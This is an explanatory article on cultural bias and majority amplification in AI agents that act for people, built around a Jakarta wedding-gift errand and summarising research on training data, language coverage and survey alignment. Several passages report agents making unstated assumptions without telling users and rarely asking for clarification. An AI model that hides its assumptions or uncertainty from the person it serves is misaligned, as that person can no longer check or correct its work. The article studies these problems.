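# Cultural bias and the amplification of majority views in AI agents that act for people

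## AI agents that act for people, and the meaning of bias and amplification

An AI agent is a language model that a developer has given tools and a goal so that it can act for a person instead of only answering. Agents now reply to messages, compare products and book travel, and in some experiments they negotiate or vote for the people they represent. People rarely spell out everything a task requires, so the agent fills in the rest with assumptions drawn largely from patterns in the text and ratings used to train the model. Cultural bias occurs when these assumptions fit some cultures much better than others. Majority amplification occurs when the assumptions follow the common case so consistently that agents make the majority's choice more often than the people they serve would. The two faults often occur together, but either can occur alone, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

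### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The system writes everything this way, including an order for a rice cooker when it shops for someone.

The probabilities depend on billions of numerical parameters, which developers set by training the model in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and intermediate versions are all public. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes up to 5.9 trillion tokens, much of it text from the web, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make each actual next token more probable. A second,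 shorter stage uses 100 billion tokens chosen to improve the model's code, mathematics and general knowledge. A third, also shorter than pretraining, uses another 50 to 100 billion to train it to handle long documents.

At this point, the model continues text well but follows requests badly. Instruction tuning, which Ettinger and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on examples of requests with good responses. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and shifts the model toward the better kind. Depending on the developer, either human raters or another model judge which answer is better. Olmo 3 then goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good attempts at a task, often one where a program can check the result. For the 32-billion-parameter version, training through the long-document stage took about 47 days, and the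 later stages took about nine. Most of the training is therefore on general text, and a comparatively short final phase shapes how the model answers. How much the mix of languages and cultures in that text skews the answers depends on the data. When an agent uses such a model, the model has a most probable way to complete nearly any request, including one that leaves out important details.

Tools turn the model's completions into actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses "tool" to mean software that lets an agent execute actions and change its environment, for example by fetching a web page or clicking a button. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much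 the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tool to call and with what inputs. A multi-step agent, which is enough for ordinary errands, also determines whether to continue. At the highest level, which the paper argues should not be developed, the model writes and runs new code.

The other addition is memory. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lists it with planning, tool use and action as the modules that turn a static model into an agent, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has nearly the same list. A memory can be as simple as a file of notes that the software saves between sessions and adds to the model's input next time, without changing the model's parameters. A note that the user is vegetarian will affect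 which restaurant the agent books. Without the note, the agent defaults to whatever its training made probable. These defaults matter more as tasks get longer, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have made substantial progress on agents that carry out longer tasks with less human oversight.

### What one errand leaves unsaid

Suppose a woman in Jakarta receives a wedding invitation from a senior colleague, whose son is marrying in Yogyakarta. She sends her agent a photograph of it with the message "Reply to this, choose a gift and book the travel." A human assistant who had worked for her for ten years could manage this. An agent with an empty memory file has only the photograph, her message and its defaults. A default is whatever the agent does or assumes when the user has not specified something.

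The reply needs a form of address. Invitations in Jakarta welcome guests as "Bapak/Ibu/Saudara/i", roughly "sir/madam/brother/sister", according to *Indonesian Wedding Ceremonies and Customs*, a guide for foreign residents on expat.or.id. A reply that opens with the colleague's first name alone, as an English-language office email might, sets a different tone. If the family would expect Javanese, the agent also has to choose a register. *LoraxBench* (2025), a test suite for 20 Indonesian languages, distinguishes formal Krama, used with parents and bosses, from casual Ngoko, used with friends. The word for "me" is *kula* in Krama and *aku* in Ngoko, and using the wrong register may seem impolite.

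The gift is harder. The invitation may well respectfully ask guests not to bring presents or flowers. expat.or.id explains that this is a polite way to ask for money, which guests put in an envelope and drop into a box at the reception desk. An agent that took the request literally would send nothing, and one whose defaults came from countries with gift registries would search for a registry. Indonesian couples don't usually have one, according to the lifestyle site Honeycombers, which suggests Rp 300,000 to Rp 500,000 in cash as a safe amount.

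A safe sum may still be wrong, because the proper amount may depend on what the colleague's family gave at an earlier wedding. *Tradisi Nyumbang*, by Lestari and Falikhatun, draws on interviews with eleven people about the custom of contributing to a neighbour's celebration. It describes how cash in envelopes bearing the giver's name replaced harvest goods. Families keep informal records of who gave what, and a family that has received a contribution is morally obliged to give in return. The earlier gift may be recorded only in a notebook at the user's mother's house.

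She also hasn't given a budget for the travel or said who is going. Guests often bring people who weren't personally invited, unless the event is a sit-down dinner, and most attend only the reception, not the ceremony, expat.or.id reports. The agent may therefore need to book one seat or four, on the morning train or the afternoon one. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, uses "book a flight" as its example of an instruction that needs more information before it can count as a goal, since it leaves open the route, time, airline and class of ticket. Many of these gaps have nothing to do with culture. Few users think to specify which sites to search, but an agent that searches only an English-language booking site will compare only the options listed there.

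People usually notice when they don't know what to do. The Japan Times (2023) describes a guest with experience of weddings in Europe and Asia who found it much harder to decide how much to give at one in Sweden, because the customs were different. The website expat.or.id tells readers to ask a colleague if in doubt, but agents seldom ask. The best controlled evidence comes from research questions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the logs of three junior researchers to compare the first and last versions of questions they had reworded. In 176 of 203 cases, the first version lacked something that the last one contained. The missing information was most often scope, such as the place or population (45% of the 176), followed by precise terms (37%) and stated preferences (33%).

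Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and gave both versions to three agents: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. When details were missing, the answers covered less of what the full question had asked for, but their citations supported their claims about as well. In most runs the agents did not indicate that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and continued. Their search terms also drew less on the user's words and more on words that appeared neither in the question nor in any document retrieved so far. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were relying on what the model learned in training.

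Removing preferences lowered the score much less than removing scope or terms, and often not by a statistically significant amount. But the score measured coverage of a research topic, where a missed preference matters little, so the result offers limited reassurance for a gift errand. Wen and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty that more searching can resolve from information that only the user has, which is more useful for the Jakarta case because Yogyakarta's gift customs are on the web and the notebook is not.

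Whether the user can see an agent's assumptions depends partly on the model. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, ran 18 models three times each on 86 everyday tasks with simulated users. GPT and Claude models, apart from the smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google's models more often made them without telling the user. The paper gives the example of someone who relies on public transport and books a room based on a travel plan, then discovers that the plan assumes a car.

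### What changes when the model acts

Given the same request, a chatbot would suggest five gifts, and the user would notice that none of them was cash and say so. An agent returns an order confirmation instead. The user doesn't see the options it ranked lower or never retrieved, so she loses the easiest chance to catch a bad default.

An agent's mistakes also differ in kind from a poor suggestion, which wastes a minute. A poor purchase costs money, and a message can't be unsent once a colleague has read it. According to expat.or.id, failing to respond to a close colleague's invitation can give serious offence and strain the relationship afterwards. When an agent votes or negotiates for someone, its mistakes also affect other people, and it starts to matter whether the agent is a delegate, who does what the person it represents would do, or a trustee, who does what it judges best for her.

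Mitchell and colleagues add that errors in multi-step agents cascade. If the agent assumes that the user will attend only the reception, it books a later train and a hotel to match, then writes to the hosts with an arrival time. The original guess now looks like a fact because both bookings and the message depend on it.

Users find agents' mistakes hard to fix. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of 31 participants, 14 encountered at least one operational error and many struggled to recover. Some agents also made incorrect assumptions about the user. Today's agents are more reliable than those in the study. But an agent that reliably finishes tasks can still be wrong about the user, and the more capable it is, the more smoothly it will complete the wrong task.

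When a user leaves a preference unstated, influences other than culture can also affect the agent's choice. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites an experiment in which many models became strongly susceptible to nudges once products matched on price and rating. An explicit profile of the user suppressed the effect. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents on underspecified tasks, found that agents rarely asked for clarification when the constraints were unclear. It advises users to say which operations an agent may perform and which need approval, and to distinguish proposed changes from applied ones. This advice follows from the findings, but the benchmark did not test it. In the wedding example, the agent would draft a reply and shortlist trains, but would not send or pay for anything until the user had looked.

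### Telling the faults apart

A dominant view is the view or practice most common in a specific population or body of text, which must be named because the dominant view can differ between them. For example, cash may be the most common gift among wedding guests in Jakarta, while boxed presents are the most common in English-language wedding advice. A reference population is the group whose views or choices serve as the comparison for the agent's behaviour.

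An agent is culturally biased when its defaults systematically favor the norms and values of some cultures over those of the people it serves. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) also excludes occasional errors, formally defining bias as a structured, repeatable deviation from a reference distribution of intended, justified or fair responses. Deviation from what people actually choose is easier to measure, but it doesn't show whether they choose well.

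Majority amplification means that the majority option takes a larger share of the agent's outputs than it has in the reference population. Machine-learning researchers use the similar term "bias amplification" with a different baseline. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of English learners' work, defines it as the gap between groups in the model's predictions minus the gap in its training data. If 50% of other students and 30% of learners had high scores in the data, and the model gave high scores to 55% and 25%, the gap would have grown from 20 points to 30, an amplification of 10 points. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how standard training can favour the majority group in this way.

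Whether an agent amplifies bias depends on the baseline it is compared with. A model could reproduce the mix of wedding customs in its training text exactly, with no bias amplification relative to that text, and still serve users in Jakarta badly because their mix of customs is different. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) holds that models typically exaggerate biases relative both to their data and to the humans who produced it. If so, there is reason to expect problems, but the claim doesn't settle whether an agent amplifies bias among its own users, because they are not the people who wrote the training text.

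Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of outputs or choices across people, whichever option is most common. The invented shares in the table show how it differs from a lean. The last column gives the chance that two guests picked at random give different kinds of gift.

| Gifts across many guests | Cash | Goods | Flowers | Two guests differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What guests would choose themselves | 60% | 30% | 10% | 54% |
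| Agents lean toward goods, variety intact | 30% | 60% | 10% | 54% |
| Agents favour cash, variety falls | 90% | 8% | 2% | 18% |
| Agents lean toward goods, variety falls | 8% | 90% | 2% | 18% |

If goods are the norm in some better-documented culture, both rows that lean toward goods show cultural bias, and one of them also shows homogenisation. The row where cash rises to 90% shows majority amplification. The agents there aren't pulled toward an outside norm, though the 40% who wanted something else could fairly call the result a lean toward their neighbours, and if most of that 40% belong to one ethnic group, it is cultural bias too. Gift amounts give a clearer example of variety lost without a lean. If a third of guests would give Rp 300,000, a third Rp 400,000 and a third Rp 500,000, but agents give Rp 400,000 for everyone, the average stays the same and there was no majority to amplify,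 but the gifts no longer distinguish close friends from distant acquaintances.

Amplification usually reduces variety, but it doesn't have to when there are three or more options. With shares of 62%, 19% and 19%, for example, cash rises slightly but the last column stays at 54%. Homogenisation can also extend well beyond one product. Song and colleagues scored how similar models are in their working habits, such as whether an agent asks questions or states its assumptions. Similarity averaged 0.93 within the GPT-5.6 family, 0.91 within Qwen and 0.77 among Claude models, compared with 0.80 across all pairs of models. These scores don't cover gift choices, so they are only a hint about gifts. Still, two guests who use models from the same family may get less independent help than they suppose.

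Stereotyping means inferring an individual's preferences from the group to which the agent assigns that person, and it can be completely invisible in overall totals. Suppose a city has two communities of equal size. In one, 80% of guests give cash and 20% give goods; in the other, the figures are reversed. An agent that guesses each guest's community from their surname and gives that community's usual gift will produce half cash and half goods, which matches the city's true shares. But it will choose the wrong gift for one guest in five. Only a comparison within each community would reveal the problem, because the majority gift's share there has risen from 80% to 100%. Such errors are likely in practice because customs change. For example, expat.or.id reports that younger ethnic Chinese Indonesians now ignore most of the wedding customs that were compulsory a decade earlier, or follow them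 to satisfy their parents.

### A majority at home, a minority in the data

The woman in Jakarta is a hard case for these definitions if her customs are common where she lives but rare in the text her agent's model learned from. If the agent ships a boxed rice cooker, it reduces the majority option's share compared with wedding guests in Jakarta, which is cultural bias and the opposite of majority amplification. But if the reference population is all the customers of a worldwide service, and most of them give boxed presents, the same rice cooker increases the majority's share. Both descriptions are correct. The first concerns how well the agent serves Jakarta, and the second concerns how a company's defaults spread across its customers. A company could truthfully publish whichever made it look better. A claim that an agent "amplifies majority views" can't be assessed unless it specifies the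 reference population.

The obvious way to correct an agent's cultural defaults is to tell it where the user is. *IndoCulture* (Mahendra, Baldwin and colleagues, 2024) tested 27 models of the time on 2,429 items that local people wrote about the customs of eleven Indonesian provinces. Adding the location improved performance, especially for larger models such as GPT-4. But Indonesia has more than 1,300 recognised ethnic groups, and the models generally did better on some provinces, such as Bali and West Java, than on others. The proportion of items specific to their own province was 58% for West Java and 90% for South Sulawesi. An agent that adopted the most common Indonesian practice as its default would therefore probably suit a West Javanese family better than one from South Sulawesi. For the South Sulawesi family, it would have replaced the customs of a foreign majority with those of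 an Indonesian majority.

Smaller reference populations help up to a point. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a set of simulated conversations in which an assistant has to infer unstated cultural constraints. The paper argues that country labels hide differences within countries, and it divides Indonesia into nine identities. It also warns that such explicit labels risk essentialism, in which a category made for testing comes to be treated as a rule about how its members behave. An agent that applied such a rule to the woman in Jakarta would be stereotyping her, even if the rule was accurate for her group.

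## How training data and language coverage shape an agent's defaults

Researchers looking for cultural bias in an agent's defaults start with its pretraining text. Few developers publish the mix of languages in that text, so researchers usually estimate it from the public web, where languages are unevenly represented.

### What the web holds and what it lacks

English is the main language of 49.5% of websites, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Spanish follows with 6.0% and German with 5.9%. The English share stayed between 49.2% and 49.7% in the year to August 2026. Only about a quarter of the world's people know English, even on a generous count of two billion speakers.

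Common Crawl, an organisation whose free copies of the web go into many training sets, checks each HTML page for 160 languages and records the main one. Some widely spoken languages have very few pages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists the page shares from a 2026 crawl, though the report was automatically generated, so its totals are rough. In that crawl, 122 language codes each cover less than 0.1% of pages. Gujarati has about 65.5 million native speakers, roughly 0.8% of humanity, but only 0.0127% of the pages. It would need more than sixty times as many pages to match its share of people. Amharic, with about 35 million native speakers, would need about ninety times as many.

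These shares are only a rough guide to what a model learns from, because pages vary greatly in length and developers filter the crawl before using it. Some filtered datasets deliberately cover more languages than others. For example, Common Crawl lists MADLAD-400, a 2023 Google dataset with 3 trillion tokens in more than 400 languages. Common Crawl considers English overrepresented and since December 2024 has invited speakers of other languages to help correct this.

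Web crawls miss anything that nobody has put online, including books that no library has scanned. A story that people tell aloud enters the data only if someone records it, writes it down and publishes it, perhaps in another language. *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* (2025), which tests models on the yokai, or supernatural beings, of Japanese tales, cites earlier work on translation that called for larger folktale collections with a wider range of cultural terms. Japanese is among the best-documented languages on the web, so the gap is presumably wider for traditions with fewer archivists.

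People also rarely write down everyday customs that everyone around them already knows. A Jakarta family, for example, has little reason to publish an explanation of the money envelope. The clearest written accounts are often English-language guides for foreigners, which describe the custom as an outsider would encounter it. A model trained on such guides may learn that guests give cash but learn little about how a family decides on the amount.

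Whether a fact has been written about in English also seems to matter. *WikiOriginQA* (2026) tests models on questions labelled by the language in which the knowledge originated. Models did better when the source was an English article or the knowledge had spread into English. They also did fairly well on Afrikaans, which has a much smaller presence on the web than many other languages. The paper attributes this to English also being an official language in South Africa, so translators bring more Afrikaans knowledge into English. On 108 questions based on Japanese sources, automatic marking rejected 79 of GPT-5's answers and 101 of Qwen3-235B's, though a manual check found some of the rejected answers acceptable. The paper notes that subjects without an English article may be harder. If so, part of the gap reflects their obscurity and would remain even with perfectly balanced data.

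### Why language is a poor guide to culture

An agent that works in Indonesian may not work from Indonesian assumptions, because a model uses the same parameters for every language and can express in fluent Indonesian something it learned from an English page. In *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues found that earlier GPT models often answered questions in other languages about holidays, songs or values with answers from English-speaking culture. Better fluency makes the problem harder to notice, because clumsy phrasing at least warns users that the model may be unreliable.

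The match between language and culture also fails in the other direction, since many cultures can share one language. People hold weddings in Spanish in Seville, Lima and Mexico City, and English is an official language in Nigeria and India as well as in Britain. An agent that infers a user's location only from their use of Spanish can narrow it to about twenty countries.

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) measured how much a question's language affects which countries a model writes about when nothing else indicates a place. It used 1,320 questions in 24 languages, covering 66 cultural subtopics from legends to commodity markets. A typical question asked what values shape family life and left the place blank, and the prompt told the model to choose one. Eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku,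 Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, answered all 31,680 versions. Most of the eight are well behind today's best. Another model then identified the countries in each answer, with 98% accuracy on a sample of 264.

Most answers concerned a country where the language of the question is official. The share of such answers ranged from 43% for Cohere's Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini, and it also varied widely by language.

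| Language of the question | Home share | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the US | Countries named, average per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31% | 2,893 | counted as home | 157 |
| Russian | 36% | 1,423 | 657 | 146 |
| Korean | 59% | 1,064 | 1,308 | 112 |
| Indonesian | 76% | 411 | 246 | 78 |
| Swahili | 78% | 230 | 389 | 89 |
| Amharic | 77% | 43 | 106 | 38 |

The number of countries named rose with the language's share of Common Crawl, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues interpret this as a benefit that speakers of poorly covered languages miss. The benefit is less clear for an agent, because an Amharic speaker who asks about family life probably wants an answer about Ethiopia rather than one that covers 157 countries.

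The home share is also a weak test of whether the answer fits the user. A reply about Mexico counts as home for any question in Spanish, even if the user is Peruvian. The figures measure only which country comes up first, and a model can name Indonesia without knowing what a family in Yogyakarta expects.

Evidence is mixed on whether prompting a model in the user's language brings its opinions closer to those of her country. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared models with the World Values Survey, in which more than a thousand people in each participating country answer the same questions. They scored the match from 0 to 1. Asking GPT-5 in Chinese instead of English raised its match with China from 0.835 to 0.860, while asking in German left its match with Germany at about 0.88. Using the local language improved the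 match in over 82% of 240 comparisons across models, countries and prompting methods. Durmus and colleagues (2023) had found no improvement from translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Durmus and colleagues tested only Claude and inferred its opinions from next-token probabilities, whereas Liu and colleagues asked models to state a percentage for each answer.

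Switching languages can also shift advice in different directions, depending on the model. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) put personal dilemmas to three models in seven languages. Using a country's own language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, while GPT-5.4's stayed much the same. A user who switches languages to get more local advice may therefore get advice that is less local, depending on which model her agent uses.

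### How Claude's manner changes with language

Researchers wrote the questions used in all the experiments described above. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* reported on 309,815 real conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. The sample drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most used languages on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language.

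A privacy-preserving tool running on Claude marked which of 339 values each response expressed. The researchers then reduced values that tended to appear together to four scales: warmth to rigour, deference to caution, depth to brevity, and candour to execution. Candour here means that Claude states its own uncertainty up front, and execution means that it delivers a polished and confident product. To avoid measuring differences between users, the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

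Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more likely to use polite language and humour and to affirm the user's ideas. It leaned most toward rigour in English and Russian, where it corrected details and asked for evidence more often. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

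The last scale may matter more for agents. Claude leaned furthest toward candour in Dutch and furthest toward execution in Indonesian. If the same pattern holds for errands, the guest in Jakarta would be less likely than a Dutch user to hear that her agent was unsure about the envelope. That is a guess, because the study covered chats, not purchases or bookings. Together, the scales also account for only 15% of the variation in Claude's values.

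Anthropic says it doesn't know what causes the differences. Training for consistent values may be less effective in languages with less data. The type of text may also differ, for example if professional writing makes up more of one language's data than another's. Some of the variation may be appropriate, since conversational norms differ between languages, and nobody has yet asked users in each language what they would prefer. So a difference between languages isn't automatically cultural bias, and the study didn't measure whether Claude's manner suits some speakers better than others.

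### What the later stages of training add

The figures for the web suggest that pretraining is a source of bias. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested whether it is the only source by putting their English questions to open models before and after the later training stages. They used normalised entropy to measure how evenly a model spread its mentions over countries. This is 1 if every country gets an equal share and 0 if a single country gets every mention.

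Evenness fell in eleven of the twelve comparisons and rose by 0.01 in the other, which involved a Gemma 2 model. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it fell from 0.79 to 0.65. That model named more countries after tuning, 174 against 117, but it also named the United States and Japan more often.

Four of the comparisons used Olmo models, whose public intermediate versions include one from just after supervised fine-tuning, the training on example answers. Nearly all the change occurred at that stage. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, evenness dropped from 0.84 to 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning and ended at 0.64. In the 32-billion-parameter version, it fell from 0.77 to 0.65 and then rose to 0.71. Preference training was not the main source of the lean toward two countries in this test, although it is often blamed for uniform answers, and pooling raters' judgments can narrow a model's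 outputs in other ways.

The paper acknowledges that a pretrained model only continues text while a tuned model gives answers, and that this difference alone could change which countries come up. The fine-tuned and final versions are both trained to answer, so the finding that later steps did little to restore the balance is more reliable than the measured size of the initial drop. The test was only in English, so it can't show whether fine-tuning has the same effect on a model's answers in Indonesian.

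Pretraining may also contribute to the bias, since the United States was already prominent in the untuned models and fine-tuning can only draw on what a model has learned. Plausibly, web data determines which customs a model knows well, and the example answers used in fine-tuning determine which of them it offers first. The example answers may have the larger effect on an agent's defaults, and they are easier to change because a set of them is tiny compared with a web crawl. But Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did not examine the example answers, so what in them favours Japan and the United States is still unknown.

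### Whether the lean is Western

The usual name for this, "Western bias", comes from surveys. Durmus and colleagues created the GlobalOpinionQA dataset and compared Claude's answers with those of people in many countries. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that five popular models gave answers closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. It also warned that models and people may arrive at survey answers in very different ways, so the results might not extend to other uses.

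Newer models give similar results on this kind of test. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, a questionnaire about cultural values. When the prompt named no culture, most of the models gave answers closest to those of the United States. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) placed five open-weight models on a map of countries drawn from values surveys, and they clustered in one small region. Telling one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, to answer as an American moved it only 0.14 closer to Americans on the paper's distance scale, since it was already close. The same instruction for Jordan moved it 4.29 closer to Jordanians.

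Liu and colleagues score a model by how many steps along the answer scale its responses would have to move to match a country's. On a question with four ordered options, a model whose answers were all one step off would score 0.67. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt, a real but not huge gap. On such a question, those scores would mean the model was off by about a third of a step for Americans and two thirds of a step for Egyptians.

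Surprisingly, Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia ranked near the top for how closely DeepSeek-R1 matched their people's answers. Liu and colleagues then compared the model with the average of human answers worldwide, which fitted those three countries better than the model did. The three countries ranked high because their opinions are close to that average, so a model with no special knowledge of Mongolia would also match it fairly well. DeepSeek-R1 fitted some developed countries better than the world average did, but it fitted most developing countries worse.

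"Western" is a fair first description of the models' survey opinions, but it fits the places they bring up less well. Leaving out home countries, the eight models in the Basque and Cardiff study mentioned Japan 13,261 times and the United States 9,518 times. Five models mentioned Japan more often, two mentioned the United States more often, and Gemini split evenly. Japan's lead is smaller than it looks, because more than a fifth of its mentions came from questions in English, where the United States counted as home and was excluded. Across the 22 languages in which both countries were foreign, Japan had 10,368 mentions and the United States 8,782, and each led in eleven. Japan also ranked only third or fourth on politics and history. "Obsessed" is therefore a bit strong, but a country outside the West was mentioned at least as often overall as the United States, which a purely Western lean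 would not predict.

A model trained on plenty of text about a country can still learn an outdated image of its people. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* compared advice from Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini with World Values Survey results in ten countries. Overall, the advice was more individualist than the values people in those countries reported, with the largest gap in Nigeria. Japan was the only country where the advice was more collectivist than respondents' values, which the paper attributes to traditional stereotypes of Japan.

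The options an agent is given also affect its defaults. *DiSCo* (2026) had six models choose among twelve cultures without telling them anything about the user. The models chose the United Kingdom or the United States about 35% of the time, compared with 17% for an even spread. They favored these two countries more than the West as a whole.

**Nordic advice.** Another experiment, *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026), left out country names and gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas about work, family, education and other parts of life. Each dilemma came with ten unlabeled answers, one for each of the ten groups of societies defined by GLOBE, a large study of culture and leadership. The researchers balanced the order of the answers so that no group benefited from being listed first. A model with no preference would have picked each group about 10% of the time.

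All 17 models picked the Nordic answer most often. Its average share was 20.2%, ranging from 16.1% for Command R to 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, and it came first in every area of life. Germanic Europe followed with 12.4%, then sub-Saharan Africa with 11.5% and the English-speaking group with 11.3%. Eastern Europe and the Middle East and North Africa each received less than 6%. If the models' choices simply reflected the amount of text on the web, the English-speaking group should have ranked first by a wide margin.

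Attitudes to hierarchy and loyalty describe the order of the groups better than "Western-centric", the term Rahman and Salam use. The Nordic answers favour equality and consensus, and the researchers think sub-Saharan Africa did well because its answers combined group loyalty with little emphasis on hierarchy. The groups that did badly gave answers that deferred to rank or stressed loyalty to one's own circle. Developers train models to be agreeable and considerate, so an answer that consults everyone may sound more like what a helpful assistant would write.

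The doubt grows because OpenAI's o3 model wrote all ten answers from descriptions of the GLOBE groups, though five reviewers and a lead reviewer checked them. The "Nordic" option is therefore one model's idea of Nordic advice, not advice collected from Finns or Danes. The experiment also had no human comparison group, and many people in Cairo or Warsaw might choose the consensual answer too if they saw all ten. The results show a strong and consistent preference in advice given in English, but they can't show how far it differs from users' own preferences. The preference still matters when an agent drafts a difficult message to a boss, because a draft that treats the boss as an equal could cause offence in an office where people expect deference.

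**Chinese and Western models.** Some evidence suggests that a model's cultural lean comes from the country where its developer works. If it does, users could choose a model from a culture near their own. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026), a four-page workshop paper, found that Western models consistently put individualist values such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favoured relational ones such as harmony. It attributes the difference to both pretraining and human feedback. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) describes an earlier comparison that found a similar but milder difference. Chinese and American models had much in common, though each also reflected some values of its home culture.

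Other comparisons point the opposite way. DeepSeek-R1, made by a Chinese company, gave survey answers that were more like Americans' answers than Chinese respondents'. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different questionnaire, and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 adapted to Chinese culture when prompted while the DeepSeek models did not. In *DiSCo*, DeepSeek V3.2 had the most concentrated cultural preferences of the six models. When Rahman and Salam grouped their 17 models by the advice the models chose, Alibaba's Qwen was in the same group as Google's and OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek was in the same group as Anthropic's and Meta's.

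These findings are compatible because Kan and colleagues compared models with one another, while the survey studies compared models with people. A Chinese model could put more weight on harmony than an American one does and still be closer to the average American than to the average person in China. In that case, someone in Chengdu who switched from the American model to the Chinese one would get an agent closer to local values, but still not a close match. Models trained for a particular country or language are a separate matter, since their developers choose the data with that population in mind.

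*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (September 2026), the most recent comparison, measured how far three models' answers were from those of populations in three countries. The models differed in which countries they matched well, but none matched its own country of origin best. Part of the explanation was how widely people's answers varied, rather than the values they expressed. Answers from Slovakia and the United States varied widely, and the models' answers tended to vary too little to match them. A model can therefore misrepresent Americans even when its typical answer matches theirs, because it leaves out the many Americans who disagree.

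## How generalising from the common case favours the majority

An agent can amplify the majority's preference even when its training data represent the minority accurately. Suppose 70% of its users want option A and 30% want B, and the training data record exactly those proportions, but nothing in a request shows which kind of user sent it. If the agent always chooses A, it satisfies none of the users who want B, and A makes up 100% of its choices although only 70% of users want it.

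The agent could choose at random instead, picking A 70% of the time. That keeps A's share at 70%, but an A user gets A with probability 0.7 and a B user gets B with probability 0.3. The proportion of satisfied users is therefore 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Asking satisfies everyone, but each user has to answer a question. The figures below assume that no user overrides the agent's choice.

| What the agent does | A's share of choices | All users satisfied | A users satisfied | B users satisfied |
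|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 100% | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Chooses at random, 70 to 30 | 70% | 58% | 70% | 30% |
| Asks | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy and proportional representation conflict here because the agent doesn't know which option each user wants, and mixing the two strategies doesn't remove the conflict. If 70% of users want A and the agent picks A with probability q, it satisfies 0.3 + 0.4q of them, which is highest when it always picks A. The same holds for any majority, however small. With a 51 to 49 split, always choosing A would satisfy 51% of users, and choosing in proportion would satisfy 50.02%. A developer who tuned the agent to satisfy the most users would disregard what almost half of them want for a gain of about one percentage point in satisfied users.

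Whether an agent should ask the user depends on how annoying the question is. Suppose 70% of users want A, and the annoyance cancels a fraction c of the value of getting the right choice. Asking is then better than always choosing A if c is below 0.3. If 99% of users wanted A, c would have to be below 0.01. An agent that weighs questions this way will rarely ask about things that only a small minority wants.

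Asking also helps only if the agent uses the answers. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a baseline system, trained by reinforcement learning, that asked eight users with different preferences the same three questions in the same order. Asking everyone the same first question was reasonable because the system had no information about them yet, but it could have used their earlier answers to choose the second and third.

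Language models have trouble choosing at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that when models had to pick evenly among several options, more than 94% of calls returned the same one. Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* addresses this by telling the model to write a random string first and derive its choice from that. An agent could also call a random-number tool. Still, few wedding guests would want an agent to choose their gift at random.

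### Prediction alone does not favour the majority

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that next-token prediction favours probable continuations and smooths over outliers, apart from any bias in the data. This seems to conflate predicting the next token with choosing which token to output. A model does best in pretraining when its next-token probabilities match the true proportions. If 70% of texts continue with A, the best prediction for A is 0.7, and a model that predicted 1 would do very badly on the other 30%.

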